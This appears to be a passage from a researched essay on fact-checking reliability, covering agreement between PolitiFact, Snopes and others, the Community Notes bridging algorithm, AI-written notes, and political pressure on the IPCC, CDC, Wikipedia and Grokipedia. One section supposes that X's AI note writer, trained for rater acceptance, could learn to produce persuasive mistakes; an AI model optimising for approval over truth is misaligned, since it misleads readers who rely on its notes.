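Markowitz and colleagues also took 100 PolitiFact fact-checks at random and looked for the same claims elsewhere. FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes eight, and both agreed with PolitiFact every time on whether the claim was true. They then checked ten statements themselves without using any published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight, and three of the four agreed on the other two.

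In all these studies, the fact-checkers had chosen the claims themselves. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by having three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 articles. Facebook had selected the articles, largely with software, as popular or possibly misleading. The fact-checkers could answer "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Kappa, in a version for more than two judges, was only 0.38.

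### Why the results look so different

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In Allen and colleagues' data, every pair of fact-checkers agrees when all three do, and one pair in three agrees when two do. The average pair therefore agreed on 49.3% + 42.0%/3, or 63% of the articles. That is almost the same as Lim's 64%, and not far below Lee and colleagues' 70%:

| Study | Same rating | A more generous count |
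|---|---|---|
| Lim | 64% | 92% with the same or a close rating |
| Lee and colleagues | 70% | 99.9% without a real contradiction |
| Allen and colleagues | 63% | 91% with at least two of three agreeing |

When a rating scale has many points, measured agreement between fact-checkers depends heavily on the statistic used. Suppose one newsroom rates three claims "true", "mostly true" and "half true", and a stricter one rates each claim one step lower. Their exact agreement is 0%, but their agreement within one step is 100% and the correlation between their ratings is 1.

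Agreement also depends on what is being rated. In Allen and colleagues' study, the fact-checkers' detailed accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. Whole articles are also harder to rate than single sentences, because an article can contain ten true statements and one false one. By contrast, the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports that fact-checkers reached similar conclusions on 95% to 100% of the claims they had both checked in campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012. An advertisement has a fixed script, so nobody has to guess what the speaker said. The study could compare only conclusions, because FactCheck.org, one of the three organisations, doesn't use a rating scale.

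Deciding whether two articles check the same statement takes judgment. Two people did this independently for Markowitz and colleagues and disagreed on 7% of the statements. Matching too loosely creates false disagreements, like those over the Capitol riot, while matching too strictly leaves mainly the simplest claims, on which fact-checkers probably agree most.

Fact-checkers don't always work independently. When the rapper DMX had a heart attack in April 2021, Snopes rated a rumour that he had just been vaccinated against COVID-19 "unproven". Three days later PolitiFact rated it "false" and cited Snopes's article. Although the ratings differed in this case, PolitiFact routinely reads earlier fact-checks, so some of the agreement in these studies probably comes from shared sources.

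### Can politics be fact-checked?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checking has more fundamental problems than inconsistency. They say that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before anyone can know. They also argue that fact-checkers wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate, and they object to how fact-checkers select statements.

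The governor's sentence about unemployment has the first of these problems, because it gets a single rating but contains two claims, one about a number and one about what caused it to fall. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021) found that 279 of 858 randomly sampled articles (33%) gave one rating to a statement containing several claims.

Predictions are hard to fact-check, as Barack Obama's promise that "if you like your health care plan, you can keep it" shows. PolitiFact rated it "true" in 2008 and named it Lie of the Year in 2013, as IVN's *How reliable are fact check sources* points out. In 2008, when Obama was a candidate describing a proposal, a reporter could check what it would allow, but not how insurers would behave under a law Congress had not yet written.

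In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn some of their examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and had not counted how often the faults occurred. Amazeen also presented a study that found a high level of consistency between fact-checkers.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, not because they have all found the truth. He also said that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

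Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't rule out a shared bias. A better test is whether people with different politics reach the same answers. Allen and colleagues tested this by showing the headlines and opening sentences of their 207 articles to 1,128 Americans and forming groups with equal numbers from each political side. When participants could see who had published an article, the ratings of a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score. The fact-checkers' average correlation with one another was 0.62, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the publisher's name, a group needed 12 people to do about as well.

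This comparison slightly favours the groups, because an average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them. If the three were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.58 with their average would correspond to about 0.50 with a single fact-checker. Even so, balanced groups would probably not come so close if the professionals' scores mostly reflected their politics.

The result doesn't answer Uscinski's other objection. Eight people and three journalists can agree that a governor deserves credit for falling unemployment without any of them knowing what caused it. When a statement can be divided, the simplest remedy is to rate its parts separately. "Unemployment has nearly halved" could be rated "true", and "because of the governor" could be left unrated.

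### Biased verdicts and biased selection

A fact-checker could rate every statement correctly and still mislead readers through its choice of which statements to check. Suppose politicians from two parties are equally honest, and a newsroom checks 60 statements from each. Its reporters are more suspicious of the first party and search harder for its mistakes. They find 40 false statements from that party and 20 from the other. Every rating is correct, but the newsroom's tally makes the first party look twice as dishonest.

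The evidence on bias in verdicts is mixed but fairly reassuring. Allen and colleagues' balanced groups agreed with fact-checkers about equally well on political and non-political articles. However, individual participants who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more than others did. The fact-checkers may lean left, or Democrats in the sample may have judged these articles better, and the data can't distinguish the two. In a poll that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased. Researchers could test for bias in verdicts directly by giving fact-checkers the same statement attributed to different speakers.

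Newsrooms select claims differently, whether or not their selection is biased. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes rated 28.65% of its claims "true" or "mostly true", compared with 10.95% for PolitiFact. PolitiFact says that it tries to choose facts from both parties "without keeping count", and that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. Those are sensible priorities for a newsroom, but they make a politician's overall record on PolitiFact a poor measure of honesty. Wagner found no systematic bias over three months, which is some reassurance. Markowitz and colleagues also tried to compare presidents, but PolitiFact's 11 ratings from Joe Biden's first 100 days, six of which matched entries from the *Post*, were too few to show much.

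Fact-checkers never rate most statements. Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* counted 976 local fact-checks, covering just over 1,300 claims, between January 2022 and that November's elections, while thousands more claims went unchecked. Lack of money is one likely reason. In IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), about three-quarters of the organisations that gave a budget had $500,000 or less for the year. A politician may therefore have no "false" ratings because nobody checks claims in their state, rather than because they are honest.

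### A verdict withdrawn

In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made and came from a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim "pants on fire", relying partly on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus. On 14 May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural jump from animals were both still viable explanations. Three days later, PolitiFact removed its verdict from its database. Its editors said in a note that the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus was now more widely disputed, and they called Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

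PolitiFact's withdrawal didn't mean that Yan was right. Even if the virus leaked from a laboratory, it could have been a natural virus that staff had collected, not a man-made one. That August, most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. PolitiFact's mistake was to treat the claim as ridiculous rather than unproven, when the experts it relied on could not be that certain.

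PolitiFact's own rules made this mistake easier. They put the burden of proof on Yan, so the editors could defend a rating of "false" because she had not proved her claim. Their later description, "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", fits none of PolitiFact's six ratings, though it fits Snopes's "unproven" well. PolitiFact also says that it rates statements on the information known at the time. Under a strict reading of that rule, new doubts in 2021 were no reason to withdraw a verdict from 2020. The editors made the better choice and withdrew it anyway, but it had stood for eight months. Anyone who copied the rating into another database during that time would still have "pants on fire" unless they went back to check.

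## How Community Notes decides by agreement between opposed raters

PolitiFact's three editors settle a rating by majority vote, and Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, began in a similar way. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes an early rule under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". An organised group could win such a vote. In March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), Twitter replaced voting with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

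### Who writes and who rates

To join, people need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They can write notes once their ratings have matched the final outcome often enough.

Raters rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The algorithm then labels the note helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings, and X shows the public only the notes labeled helpful. The algorithm recalculates the scores every hour, so a note can appear under a post and later disappear.

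X publishes both the code and the ratings for Community Notes. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, and 99.7% of its results matched X's. Outsiders can't check PolitiFact's rulings this way, because its editors decide them in meetings.

### The model

The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

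"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings, the rater intercept measures how generous a rater is, and the rater factor places that person on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers this scale from which people tend to rate the same notes alike, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The note factor shows which end of the scale the note appeals to, and the note intercept is the approval that remains after allowing for everything else.

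The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × Σ(intercepts²) + 0.03 × Σ(factors²)

The last two terms penalize large intercepts and factors. The penalty is five times as high for an intercept as for a factor of the same size, so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint whenever it can. If the left loves a note and the right rejects it, a large factor predicts both reactions, while a high intercept would make the predictions for the right worse. If both sides love the note, only a high intercept fits the ratings, because a factor raises the prediction for one side and lowers it for the other.

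A note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to be shown, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). It must also pass other checks, including a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The penalty holds down the intercept of a note with few ratings, so whether a note reaches 0.40 depends on how many ratings it has as well as on its quality.

### Four raters and two notes

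Suppose one note disputes a senator's claim about jobs, and another says a photograph of a flood is from 2019. Ida, Joe and Kay are on the left and Lars is on the right. Earlier ratings have fixed their factors and an overall mean of 0.3. All four raters are equally generous, so their rater intercepts are zero.

| Rater | Rater factor | Jobs note | Photo note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | +1 | 1 | 1 |
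| Joe | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kay | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lars | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each note has three helpful ratings out of four, so a vote would treat them the same. Minimising the total above gives very different scores:

| Note | Note intercept | Note factor | Predicted rating from the left | Predicted rating from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Photo | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

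The photo note clears the 0.40 threshold and the jobs note doesn't. A reader can roughly check each intercept by hand by subtracting the overall mean from the midpoint of the left's and right's average ratings. For the jobs note, the left's average is 1 and the right's is 0, so the midpoint is 0.5, which is 0.2 above the mean. For the photo note, the averages are 0.67 and 1, and the midpoint is 0.53 above the mean. The penalties then shrink both figures slightly.

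If Lars had never rated the jobs note, all its ratings would be "helpful", but its intercept would fall to 0.12 and its factor would rise to 0.58. With no ratings from the right, either number could account for the left's approval, and the model penalizes a large factor less than a large intercept.

X would not show a real note on four ratings, but Lars's rating counts for as much as the other three together, which illustrates a weakness: a few people on the scarcer side can decide the result. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. The note was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty other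 such appeals from that channel and one other.

As an added safeguard, X's core model drops raters who have no record of recognising notes that both sides like. In the 2022 version, raters had to match the provisional result at least 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed roughly half of all raters. Such filters keep out vandals, but they can also remove people who are right when most raters are wrong.

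### How many notes appear, and how soon

About 10% of proposed notes on X are ever shown. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share had been broadly declining since May 2024. A shortage of ratings is only part of the reason. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a decision, Miller and colleagues found that raters accepted 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, leaving four in five undecided.

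Notes also arrive late. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Most of a post's viewers see it in the first few hours. Some of the delay is deliberate. X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three hours if a model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status.

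Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached. A reader who sees a post in its first hour doesn't benefit from a note added later, and the lack of a note at that point is no evidence that the post is true.

### How accurate the notes are

The 97% accuracy figure given earlier is the most favourable evidence, but it comes from a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. Contributors could find authoritative medical sources on those subjects, but such sources are much harder to find an hour after a disputed election result. The study also came before X opened the programme to AI writers. For both reasons, the figure may not hold for today's notes on politics.

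Some of the notes' accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues also mention work by Zhao and Naaman, who found that community notes were faster than professional fact-checks but tended to build on them for common topics. Having fewer fact-checkers would therefore probably weaken notes on the rumours that spread most. Borenstein and colleagues' comparison of sources, described earlier, doesn't show what share of all notes cite fact-checkers.

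### Accepted is not the same as true

The note intercept measures how helpful raters on both sides find a note, and the formula contains no term for whether the note is true. Suppose a post alleges that officials rigged a vote count, and a note correctly says that they did not. If raters on the left find the note helpful and raters on the right do not, it gets the same scores as the jobs note and stays hidden, however good its sources are. Something similar happened to the notes on the Los Angeles mayoral count.

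A false note can score highly when raters on both sides share the error. Suppose a post says, correctly, that sugar does not make children hyperactive. A contributor adds a note saying that it does, with a link to a parenting website. Ida, Joe, Kay and Lars, who all believe this from seeing children at birthday parties, rate the note helpful. Its intercept is 0.67, higher than that of the accurate photo note.

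X has a partial remedy. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, and if that tag is unexpectedly common among raters who, according to the model, were unlikely to use it, X (2025) raises the threshold for the note or blocks it. This can catch only mistakes that some raters recognise.

The result also depends on who the raters are. Simulations in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) indicate that the algorithm's estimate of quality is anchored to the average viewpoint of the raters. If many more people on the left joined in the example above and the middle of the scale moved 0.4 towards them, Ida, Joe and Kay would have factors of 0.6 and Lars would have −1.4. The jobs note's intercept could then rise from 0.19 to 0.39, almost to the threshold, without any change in the predicted ratings, the note or the evidence for it.

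The formula also allows for only one line of division among raters, but *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found two on X. A note could now unite the two ends of the main scale and still split raters along the second line. Wojcik and colleagues tested a second factor in 2022 and found that it barely improved the predictions, but their data came from a few thousand raters, all in the US.

### The case for a rule based on trust

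Defenders can reply that a correction is useless if the people who need it don't believe it. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, has supported the programme since 2022 partly because crowdsourced corrections can have a legitimacy that professional ones lack.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, tested this by surveying its users. Democrats rated notes chosen by bridging algorithms about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the simpler methods. Republicans, who tend to trust fact-checkers least, rated them about ten points more helpful.

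In the December 2021 survey, seeing a note chosen by the new method also made people 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In April 2022, the figure was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. The lower figure is probably a better guide to an average note's effect, because the company had used the December survey to choose between algorithms, and choosing a winner this way usually inflates its result slightly. However, the April survey also included notes that were not good enough to be shown, which may have lowered the effect.

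This is good evidence that bridging selects corrections people will listen to, but the surveys did not test whether those corrections are more accurate than a newsroom's. ISD also suggests that there may be a trade-off between trust and coverage. If X lowered its threshold to cover more controversial posts, it would show more notes that one side rejects, and that side might stop trusting the rest.

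### Notes written by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street, counted 24 active AI accounts in the first seven months. They wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. By June 2026, X's Community Writer alone was proposing 41% of all notes and supplying just over half of those shown. Miller and colleagues report that, by September, AI writers had helped to increase the number of notes shown each day by 86%.

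An AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes before its work goes to human raters. It can then publish up to 50 notes a day if its accepted notes outnumber its rejected ones by 10% of its submissions, and up to 500 if the margin is 20%.

R Street found that raters accepted 18.0% of AI notes, more than double the rate for human ones. The difference may come from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes. X gives AI writers lists of posts on which users have asked for a note, and the Community Writer uses a model to pick those most likely to get an accepted one. AI notes do add coverage, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June had only AI-written notes.

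X trained one of the Community Writer's two writing models on notes that people had found helpful, and uses another model to discard drafts that raters probably won't accept. It also deletes notes that are doing badly. These steps all favor notes that raters will accept, so where acceptance and truth differ, as with the sugar note, the Community Writer could learn to produce persuasive mistakes. It does search for sources, and one of its filters checks whether a cited page contains the image in question. But Miller and colleagues judge its notes by the same human ratings it was built to do well on, so their results cannot show whether it is also getting more accurate.

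Community Notes is limited by how much attention human raters give it. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters, while the typical human note had 23. Only 41% of the people who rated a first draft came back to rate the second.

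### Meta's version

Meta uses a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where it has replaced the company's professional fact-checking programme in the US. According to *Facebook Community Notes*, a copy of Meta's help text, the system infers who disagrees with whom only from past ratings, as X's does.

In September 2026, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million people in the US who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this amounts to only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Meta's figures omit how many notes people proposed and how many misleading posts went without one. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that Instagram's notes covered only 3% of the false posts that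 one fact-checking website had debunked. That sample comes from a single website, but some notes can clearly reach a large audience even when very few false posts get one.

The November midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that contributors added notes to politicians' posts, but some of the notes did not check a fact. When raters judge whether a note is helpful, they can favor useful background or a good rejoinder as readily as a correction.

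Meta is also testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public can't see them yet and that Meta is still paying for professional fact-checking there during the test. A network of 47 fact-checking organisations and Meta's Oversight Board have asked Meta not to replace professional fact-checking with notes. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that Meta has suggested its work with fact-checkers could end.

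## Political pressure on curators

Meta pays the fact-checkers it works with, so a change in its policy can take away much of a newsroom's income. For other curators, the pressure may come from a government with the right to approve a report's wording or appoint judges, a court that can order a publisher to delete a page, or an organised group that can take over an open project from inside.

### Governments in the editing room

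The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, makes political approval part of its procedure. Scientists write the chapters of each report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates accept the chapters without editing them, but they go through the summary line by line with the scientists, and everyone must agree on each sentence. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

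At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, government delegates cut most of the section on international cooperation from the summary of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter that the section summarized, complained that almost 75% of the text was gone, in some cases because one or two countries had objected. The delegates also removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, a sensitive subject in climate negotiations. The full report kept this material.

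Stavins was describing one badly damaged section. When Katharine Mach, a climate scientist, and her colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries, they found that most changes added explanation or made the text clearer, and that governments rarely failed to agree. The process therefore seems to do harm mainly by leaving findings out. Oil exporters and low-lying island states have both accepted every sentence that survives, which is good evidence that those sentences are not slanted, but a finding may be missing only because one government disliked it.

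### Replacing the judges

In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and an anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 members of the panel that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, saying they had conflicts of interest and approved almost anything. The new members voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 shots and for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns.

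The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, a federal judge found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The judge blocked 13 of them from serving, set aside the panel's votes, and blocked a separate CDC decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges questioned how the order was written. By then the panel had cancelled two meetings and lacked enough members to make recommendations.

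President Trump responded to the setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports.

The March ruling was about the panel's members and how Kennedy chose them. It protected the earlier recommendations, but the panel can't revise them in response to new evidence while it is unable to meet.

For years, the CDC's web page on autism said that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, without any vote, the agency rewrote the page to call this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading stayed, with an asterisk explaining that the agency had kept it under an agreement with a senator.

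By that standard, nobody could settle a claim that something has no effect, because every study has a margin of error and a small enough harm could always go undetected within it. Cochrane's authors write "little or no difference" when the margin is narrow enough. The CDC could have reported how large an effect the existing studies leave possible, but it reported only that they don't rule one out.

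### Capture from inside

Croatian Wikipedia had the same open rules as other editions, but for about a decade a small group of its administrators decided how to interpret them. The group blocked editors who disagreed, and some members used extra accounts to win votes. In 2021, an outside expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that the group had promoted a nationalist version of history. For example, editors described Jasenovac as a "collection camp", although Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma there.

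Newspapers had covered the problem in 2013, and Croatia's education minister had told students to use other sources. Editors inside the project could do little, because the people who judged their complaints belonged to the group. Volunteers from other language editions eventually stepped in and banned one leading administrator from all Wikimedia sites in November 2020. Others lost their powers soon afterwards.

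Serbian and Bosnian speakers can read Croatian easily and have their own Wikipedias, so they could see how differently the Croatian edition described the same events. A small edition in a language with no close relatives could probably stay captured for longer.

### Money, reach and visas

When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the US, he said they had been "too politically biased". The director of the International Fact-Checking Network replied that fact-checkers had never removed posts and had only added information. Meta had decided how many people would see a post after it received a bad rating.

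Zuckerberg did not say how many verdicts he considered biased. The ratings by politically balanced groups, described earlier, are some evidence against bias in the verdicts, but not against bias in which claims fact-checkers chose to check.

The US programme ended that April. Meta had been one of the largest sources of income for many fact-checkers, and those outside the US still depend on it even though it has ended its US programme. The number of active projects has fallen since 2024, though nobody has shown how much of the decline is due to Meta.

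Fact-checkers may also find it harder to enter the US. In December 2025, the State Department told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to consider refusing those who had taken part in "censorship" of Americans.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

In August 2025, US House Republicans James Comer and Nancy Mace opened an inquiry into organised efforts to manipulate Wikipedia articles, especially on Israel. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records that included identifying details of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. In October, Senator Ted Cruz sent the foundation questions about left-wing bias.

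The concern had some basis, since the arbitrators had themselves banned editors for misconduct on articles about Israel. But the request for names could frighten off careful editors as well as dishonest ones, because many editors write about dangerous subjects under pseudonyms.

The Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation for defamation in 2024 over a Wikipedia article that reported accusations that the agency was a government propaganda tool. The Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to disclose details of the editors involved, and a judge threatened to have Wikipedia blocked in India. The Foundation eventually agreed to pass the court papers to the editors without publishing their names.

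In October 2024, the court also ordered the Foundation to take down a separate Wikipedia article about the lawsuit, and the article became unavailable worldwide. India's Supreme Court overturned that order in May 2025. It had already set aside another order about the ANI article because it was too broad. Neither ruling settled whether the accusations against ANI were true.

### Is Wikipedia slanted?

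Many American conservatives say that Wikipedia leans left. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) looked for slant in the news sources cited on the pages of British MPs. The researchers labelled news sites as left, centre or right and gave each page a score:

score = left-leaning citations / (left-leaning + right-leaning citations)

A page with six left-leaning citations and two right-leaning ones scores 0.75. Conservative and Labour pages had sharply different scores. At the cut-off where the parties differed most, the gap between their shares of pages scoring below it was 54 percentage points.

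But newspapers may write more about the party they support, which would give editors more of that coverage to cite. The researchers also classified some sites by whether their names contained "labour" or "conservative", which could have widened the gap even if editors were not biased.

Other researchers have counted positive and negative language. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that one such study found a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. This method can't separate unfair editing from bad behaviour by politicians, since an accurate article about a minister jailed for fraud would also contain negative language.

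Vlahos and colleagues used four language models to rate bias in 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The scale ran from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The models rated 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles and 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased in either direction.

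| Model acting as judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35% | 15% |
| Grok | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 84% |

The 29.7% figure means little by itself because the judges differed so much. Using only Claude would have given 65%, and using only DeepSeek 10%. The comparison is more reliable because every judge rated Wikipedia as more neutral, including Grok, the model that writes Grokipedia.

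Vlahos and colleagues then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. On Wikipedia, politicians from parties more supportive of gay rights or more open to immigration had slightly more favourable articles. The gay-rights effect was 0.08 points on the four-point range for each standard deviation, a typical step along the experts' scale. Economic views made no significant difference. On Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.22 points with each such step to the economic right and fell by about 0.1 points with support for gay rights.

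The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, which could have biased the ratings in Wikipedia's favor. Removing the definition from the instructions for 100 pairs left 86% of the ratings unchanged. A harder problem is that nobody compared the ratings with those of human readers, and the four models may all be biased toward Wikipedia's style.

Together, these studies suggest that political biographies lean modestly towards social liberals, much less than critics such as Elon Musk allege. The studies measure tone and sources, so they can't show how many statements are false. Editors can also slant an article using only true statements.

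### Larry Sanger's ban

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, has spent years trying to change how its editors make decisions. He wants Wikipedia to drop its source blacklists, allow competing articles on the same subject, and require its most powerful editors to give their real names. In June 2026, he asked editors to recognise a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. Its goals included allowing more sources and making decisions more transparent, according to Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*. Sanger said the aim was to stop Wikipedia from being exclusively "globalist, academic, secular and progressive".

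While editors debated the proposal, Sanger told his 91,000 followers on X about it and linked to the discussion. Wikipedia's rules forbid canvassing, or inviting people to a discussion in order to sway its result. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that an administrator had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier. He had also said on an Indian podcast that people who saw an anti-Hindu bias should join his project and "learn how to play the game".

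On 22 June, editors banned him indefinitely. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editor who closed the discussion found a clear consensus that the banned user had canvassed and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many also feared that he was calling for people to expose editors' identities, which can lead to prison in some countries. Milder penalties, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, did not win enough support.

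Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court". He said he had not asked anyone to take his side, and that he wanted senior editors to identify themselves, not to be exposed by others. The process went wrong when an administrator imposed the ban before the required 72 hours of discussion were over. Another administrator lifted the ban and reimposed it about ten hours later. One editor argued in the comments on Bri and colleagues' report that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough.

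Wikipedia's ban of its co-founder for canvassing was consistent with its rules, though the length of the ban was a matter of judgment. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), a long-standing Wikipedia editor points out that outside invitations bring in a selected group of people and hide that selection from everyone else. The editor concedes that less prominent articles often get too little attention, and describes repairing biased ones.

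Wikipedia's ban on recruiting people for a vote also has a drawback. Because decisions depend on who takes part, the ban protects the current mix of editors. Someone who thinks that mix is the problem has to wait for new people to join and learn the rules.

### Grokipedia

Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", built a competitor. His company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it now has more than six million. Grok writes the articles and chooses the sources. Readers can only suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects.

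Grokipedia started largely as a copy of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that 56% of the launch articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Their similarity in meaning to the matching Wikipedia articles averaged 0.90, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Two articles on the same subject will score fairly high even without copying, so shared mistakes are better evidence. An article on an Indian power station had no notice but reproduced Wikipedia's wording, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

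The citations differed more than the text. Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted them by the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to publications, most of which have no rating:

| Rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times. Using Wikipedia's ratings to judge a rival is not quite fair, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia business. But an independent scale gave a similar result: 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations went to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

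Grokipedia has changed since then. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, since updated) compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions from September 2026. The Grokipedia versions relied less than Wikipedia on academic and news sources, and more on think tanks, campaign groups and posts by private individuals. When Grokipedia launched, Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among its 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. They classified whole websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

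*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's. This was true for only about half of Democrats. The author's apparent politics shifted with the politician's own about twice as much on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so the most liberal Democrats got more liberal-sounding biographies on Grokipedia.

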